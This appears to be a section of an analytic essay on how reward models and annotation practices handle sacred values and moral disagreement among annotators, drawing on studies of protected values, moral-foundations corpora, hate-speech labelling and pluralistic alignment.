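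A large penalty no longer imitates strict priority when a violation is uncertain. With a penalty of 1,000, a system that maximizes its expected reward will accept a 0.4% risk of a violation for a benefit of 5, because the risk lowers its expected reward by only 4. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero. But strict priority would be unworkable here. Almost any action carries some tiny risk of something terrible, so a system that put minimizing that risk first would hardly ever consider benefits.

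In practice, developers usually don't choose the penalty. The reward model estimates it from annotators' choices. Suppose annotators prefer the answer without a violation 999 times out of 1,000. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the violation then lowers an answer's score by ln(999), or about 6.9 points. An improvement in style that wins 73 comparisons out of 100 raises the score by about 1 point. If such improvements add up, seven of them outweigh a violation that nearly every annotator rejected. A real reward model may not add them up so neatly, but training pushes the language model toward whatever combinations score highest. And if only a minority of annotators hold the value sacred, pooling everyone's choices makes the penalty smaller still.

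### How firmly people hold their sacred values

A reward model would lose little by weighing values against other benefits if people didn't really hold those values this strictly. Baron and Leshner tested how serious people are by interviewing 50 students about 13 situations, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or removing organs from dying patients without consent. On average, 57% said that a situation was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked these students to think of benefits that would justify it, they could do so about half the time, but they changed only 10% of their absolute answers.

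So the students were more stubborn than the paper's summary suggests. It describes protected values as "labile and amenable to challenge", which fits the later experiments better. In those, people were less likely to call a value absolute when the harm was small or improbable, and they settled conflicts between two protected values much as they settled other conflicts. Baron and Leshner suggest that some absolute statements are careless generalizations, like agreeing that all apples are red before thinking of a green one.

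If that is right, a large penalty may describe many people, including their tolerance for small risks, better than a strict ban would. Taking every absolute claim literally also causes a problem when values are averaged, because if one person puts an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else thinks.

But this doesn't make it safe to treat sacred values as very strong ordinary preferences. As Baron and Leshner point out, people who find they have acted against a value may regret what they did and keep the value. How someone proposes the trade also matters. A student who can imagine a good enough reason to cut down a forest, such as a cure for cancer, may still be angry at an offer of cash.

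### Absolute rules in developers' documents

Another reply is that developers don't have to express every value through the reward. They can also write absolute rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on the model's judgment but also lists "hard constraints". Anthropic gives the example that Claude should never provide significant help with a bioweapons attack, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports another, that it must not "kill or disempower" humanity. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a section of "red-line principles", some of which bind the company more than the model. For example, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to deliberately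 compromise the model's objectivity.

A rule written as absolute may become only a very strong preference in a model trained by rewarding answers that comply. A separate filter that blocks forbidden answers regardless of their score is closer to a true constraint because no benefit can outweigh it, though the filter can still fail to recognize a forbidden answer.

Developers also choose what these rules protect. The examples above concern catastrophes and the company's own conduct, not a religious family's kitchen or a country's nuclear energy program. A developer could not turn everything that some user holds sacred into a hard constraint, because users' sacred values conflict, as they may when two people hold the same land sacred.

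For values like these, the Iranian studies suggest the more modest aim of recognizing when a value is sacred to someone and not offering a price for it. Dehghani and his colleagues thought symbolic gestures, such as an apology for past disrespect, might achieve more than money in such conflicts. They did not test this in Iran, but a chatbot advising a negotiator could at least raise the possibility before suggesting a larger payment. Likewise, if a family won't cook in a pan that once held pork, a chatbot could help them choose a new one without calculating how much they would save by washing the old one.

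## Disagreement between annotators and ways to combine their judgments

A chatbot can avoid putting a price on somebody's sacred value only if it detects that the value is at stake. Developers can train it to detect such values using texts that people have labeled, but annotators often disagree about which moral concern a text expresses, or whether it expresses one at all.

### From several labels to one

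Dehghani's group built two of the standard collections of such texts. The earlier one, the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* by Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, contains 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election. At least three trained undergraduates read each tweet and chose from ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each foundation (purity and degradation, for example), or marked it as nonmoral. They labeled the concerns a tweet expressed, whether or not they shared them. The later *Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* applies much the same method to about 16,000 comments, but labels equality and proportionality separately.

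Early on, annotators discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. But Hoover and colleagues considered moral sentiment subjective, and they discouraged shortcuts that would raise agreement but compromise the annotators' own judgment.

Agreement was low as measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median across the seven subjects was about 0.3 for care and fairness and about 0.2 for loyalty, authority and purity. These numbers are low partly because moral labels are rare. For purity in the Hurricane Sandy tweets, kappa was only 0.16, yet pairs of annotators gave matching answers about 95% of the time. They mostly agreed that a tweet had nothing to do with purity, and when one annotator did see purity, another usually didn't.

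For each tweet, the researchers kept any label that at least half the annotators had applied. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, so two were enough to keep a label. About 1,800 of the roughly 3,400 moral labels in that set rested on an exact tie, so requiring a majority would have removed more than half of the set's moral labels.

It also matters who the annotators were. Of the 13 whom Hoover and colleagues describe, ten were liberal to some degree. On a scale from 0 to 5, the annotators averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity, so people who cared little about purity decided which tweets expressed it. The researchers suspected that such differences would matter, and published the annotators' questionnaire scores so that others could check.

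Some newer datasets leave even less disagreement to study. Five graduate students annotated *MFTCXplain* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about hate speech in four languages. Two labeled the Portuguese texts, and the other three each labeled one of the remaining languages.

### Stereotypes and hate speech

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari, Dehghani and colleagues tested whether annotators' beliefs about a group affect how they label posts about it. They recruited American adults from both main parties and kept the 857 who passed checks on their attention and their understanding of hate speech. Participants rated how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent a typical member of each of eight groups was, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. They then judged 56 posts from the social network Gab that earlier annotators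 had disagreed about.

People who rated a group as more competent found more hate speech against it. Each point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more at the highest rating than at the lowest. Each point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Ratings of the group's warmth made no reliable difference.

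Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then studied 27,665 Gab posts that trained annotators had already labeled. They measured how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence and warmth in a large body of text, rather than measuring the annotators' own stereotypes. Annotators again agreed more about groups associated with competence, but the majority labeled posts about those groups as hateful less often, the reverse of the survey result. The researchers suggest that training had made these annotators more alert to attacks on marginalized groups, or that Gab contained more such attacks.

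All three types of classifier trained on the majority labels made a related mistake. They flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups associated with coldness or incompetence. The annotators may not have caused this, though. If a group's name appears mostly in hateful posts, a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of hate, even if every label is right. The only direct evidence that annotators' stereotypes affect their labels is a correlation in the survey.

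### Predicting each annotator's labels

A developer can train a model to predict each annotator's labels instead of merging them. This used to require many labels from every annotator. Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, reduced the number of labels needed by splitting the work into two stages. A small group of annotators first labels enough texts to train a shared model. Each new annotator then labels a few carefully chosen texts, which are used to adapt the model to that person. Dehghani's group tested the method on two datasets, including a new set of 2,000 Reddit posts labeled by 24 people. It predicted individual annotators' labels better than the previous best method with as little as a quarter of the original labeling budget, and its accuracy varied less from one annotator to another.

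In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) applied the same idea to the Twitter corpus, which they say had 23 annotators, not 13. They started with BERT, a small language model from 2018, and added a layer that adjusts its predictions for each annotator. The table compares their results with the agreement figures from Hoover and colleagues. The last two columns show F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses, where 100 is a perfect score.

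| Foundation | Median kappa, virtue | Median kappa, vice | F1, same prediction for everyone | F1, prediction for each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.32 | 0.35 | 67.4 | 75.1 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.36 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.18 | 62.1 | 70.0 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.19 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.19 | 56.3 | 72.9 |

Purity was the hardest concern to predict when the model made one prediction for all annotators, but nearly as easy as care when the model was given each annotator's identity. Much of the apparent noise in the purity labels is therefore consistent behavior by particular annotators.

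How annotators label tweets does not necessarily reflect their moral outlook. A simpler version of the layer stores only three numbers per annotator, for their general tendency to choose the virtue, the vice or neither. It raised the average F1 from 62.6 to 66.8, about 40% of the full layer's gain. Some annotators apply a label more readily than others. Part of the remaining gain could come from how the tweets were divided among annotators, since some groups never labeled the same tweets and may have developed different habits. Ren and colleagues had no data on the annotators' politics or questionnaire scores, so they could not check whether the labeling patterns matched the annotators' values.

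The full layer did worse than ordinary BERT at predicting majority labels, partly because it had to predict how annotators would label tweets on subjects those annotators had never seen. A developer who tests only against majority labels could therefore reject the model that best predicts individual annotators' judgments.

### Eighty-six people against fourteen

Reward models for chatbots pool people's choices in a similar way. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Eighty-six mildly prefer answer A, and the other 14 reject it absolutely, perhaps because it treats something they hold sacred as negotiable. The best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(86/14), or about 1.8, in favor of A. The gap would be the same if the 14 only slightly preferred B.

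The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose we can measure everyone's gains and losses on one scale, and each of the 86 gains 1 from getting A instead of B. If the other 14 lose 0.1 each, A is better by 84.6 in total. If they lose 10 each, A is worse by 54. The 100 choices are identical in both cases, so the developer would need more information. Asking the raters whether any benefit could change their minds, as in Dehghani's Iranian surveys, would identify the absolute refusals.

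Pooling has another odd effect when there are more than two answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot see, fitting one set of rewards to all their choices ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, so if raters compare every pair equally often, an answer that wins more often gets a higher reward.

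Now add six more answers to the example. The 86 rank A first, B second and the new answers below them. The 14 rank B first, then the new answers, and A last. If every rater compares every pair once:

- A wins 86 × 7 = 602 comparisons, all of them among the 86.
- B wins 86 × 6 + 14 × 7 = 614 comparisons, because the 86 prefer it to everything except A and the 14 prefer it to everything.

B now gets the highest reward, although 86% of raters still prefer A. With only five extra answers, A would have won by 516 to 514. So pooling can protect a minority, but only by accident. The 14 raters who prefer B prevail because they can rank six extra answers above A, and the result is the same whether they find A abhorrent or just slightly worse than the rest.

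Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters may disagree. The developer can then rank answers by a low point in the range, which favors answers that few people would score badly. In a test on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, this approach made the reward model less likely to favor harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

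### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

A developer could also stop looking for a single best answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), describes three ways to do so:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model sets out the range of reasonable answers in one response. This restores minority views that a single best answer leaves out.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. This restores the separate rankings of people or groups, which pooling merges.
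- **Distributional pluralism:** if people ask the same question many times, the model's answers match the proportions in some population. This restores the size of the split, which a majority label hides.

In the example, an Overton response would present A and explain why some people reject it. A steerable model would give B to a user who belonged to the 14. A distributional model would give B to a random 14% of users, most of whom would probably have preferred A. That is useful for simulating a survey but bad for giving advice. A distributional model would also give B just as often if the 14 barely cared. An Overton response can convey how strongly they object, but only if the model has learned this from something other than the pooled choices.

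Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, often makes pluralism harder. Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that models were usually further from the spread of human survey answers after post-training than before it. *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), reports that standard post-training made three families of models better at following instructions, but could reduce the variety of their valid answers, their match to human distributions, and their ability to adopt an unfamiliar perspective from examples in the prompt. The researchers then trained models on data from more than 40 sources, many of which record how different people answered the same question. This often improved all three, sometimes beyond the level of the original pretrained model. So these losses seem to come from what developers train for, and developers can at least partly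 reverse them.

Language models could also do better at Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked more than a thousand Americans whether responses from eight models represented their views. On average, the responses covered well under half of the distinct viewpoints. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since a response that covered every viewpoint could be too long to be useful.

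### Disagreement that may deserve no weight

Some disagreement is error. Of the 1,228 people whom Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recruited, 371 failed the study's checks, for example by misjudging posts written to be obviously hateful. A model that faithfully reproduced each annotator's judgments would also reproduce their mistakes. Developers can catch some errors by asking people to label the same item twice or explain their choice. But an annotator can be consistently wrong. If someone regularly overlooks attacks on a group because of a low opinion of it, a model could learn the pattern, but that wouldn't be a reason to give the person's judgment equal weight.

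Even a sincere moral value can support terrible conclusions. *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice* (Hoover, Atari and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence of this from five US studies, which vary in strength. Dehghani and his co-authors proposed that people are more willing to justify acts of hate when they think the targets have done something morally wrong, and that people with strong binding concerns (loyalty, authority and purity) are especially prone to this.

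The broadest study compared 3,108 counties and found more hate groups in those with stronger binding concerns, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as education, poverty and voting. But when they also accounted for differences between states, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Two surveys asked how justified it was to post hate speech, hand it out on flyers, or verbally or physically assault somebody. A one-standard-deviation rise in binding concerns multiplied the odds of a higher rating by nearly ten in a survey of 511 people about Muslims, and by about five in a survey of 355 people about Mexican immigrants. In both surveys, stronger concern for care and fairness was associated with lower ratings. Accounting for political ideology made little difference.

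The remaining studies were experiments with invented groups. In one, participants who read a more morally threatening description of immigrants called "Sandirians" had about four times the odds of giving a higher rating, though the estimate was imprecise (95% interval 1.2 to 16). The other varied which concern the group had violated. When it was a binding concern, perceived wrongdoing raised the probability of calling an act of hate at least slightly justified by an estimated 53 percentage points among people with strong binding concerns and by about 1 point among people with weak ones. The 53-point estimate was also very uncertain, with an interval from 13 to 87.

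These studies measured what people said was justified rather than what they did. Hoover and colleagues also chose real groups that the political right tends to marginalize. They call the special role of binding concerns tentative and note that these concerns also help hold communities together. *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, a study of lynching in Mexico, found that people who put more weight on binding concerns were more willing to take part in a lynching but also more supportive of calling the police.

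Filtering loyalty or purity out of a model's training as dangerous would therefore be a mistake. A chatbot can understand why a group's behavior offends someone's sense of purity without agreeing that the offense justifies an assault. But the developer has to draw that line, and can't do it by counting annotators' judgments. Overton pluralism has the same problem, because it covers only the *reasonable* answers and somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable.

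### What would justify a procedure

In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov raise this objection against all the main methods: crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions. They ask why people who reasonably disagree with an AI system's output on a controversial moral question should accept it. One possible reason is that the method tends to find the right answer. Another is that the method has political authority, as an election does even for those who lose it. They argue that none of the three methods provides either reason.

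The criticism clearly applies to the datasets above. The thirteen undergraduate annotators have no special claim to know what is impure and no democratic authority to decide it for others. A larger, more representative panel would be better evidence of what the public thinks, but its majority could still be wrong, and people aren't normally obliged to follow survey results.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, offer a partial reply. They would collect people's moral intuitions in controlled experiments, screen them for bias, and then have people justify them to one another. Any remaining conflict would go to public discussion and political decision. The screening would work best for faults that everyone recognizes, such as a judgment that changes when someone relabels the options. It is harder to apply to a concern like purity,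 which one person regards as a bias and another as a basic part of morality. Cecchini and colleagues don't claim to remove this problem, since they leave such conflicts to politics.

Another reply is that many questions don't need a common answer. If a family asks whether to keep using a pan that once held pork, a steerable model can follow the family's standards, and nobody else has to accept the result. This works less well when one decision affects many people. A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, whatever its users think about the group it attacks. Predicting each annotator's judgment can show the platform who would object to either choice, but the platform still has to explain why its decision should bind them.
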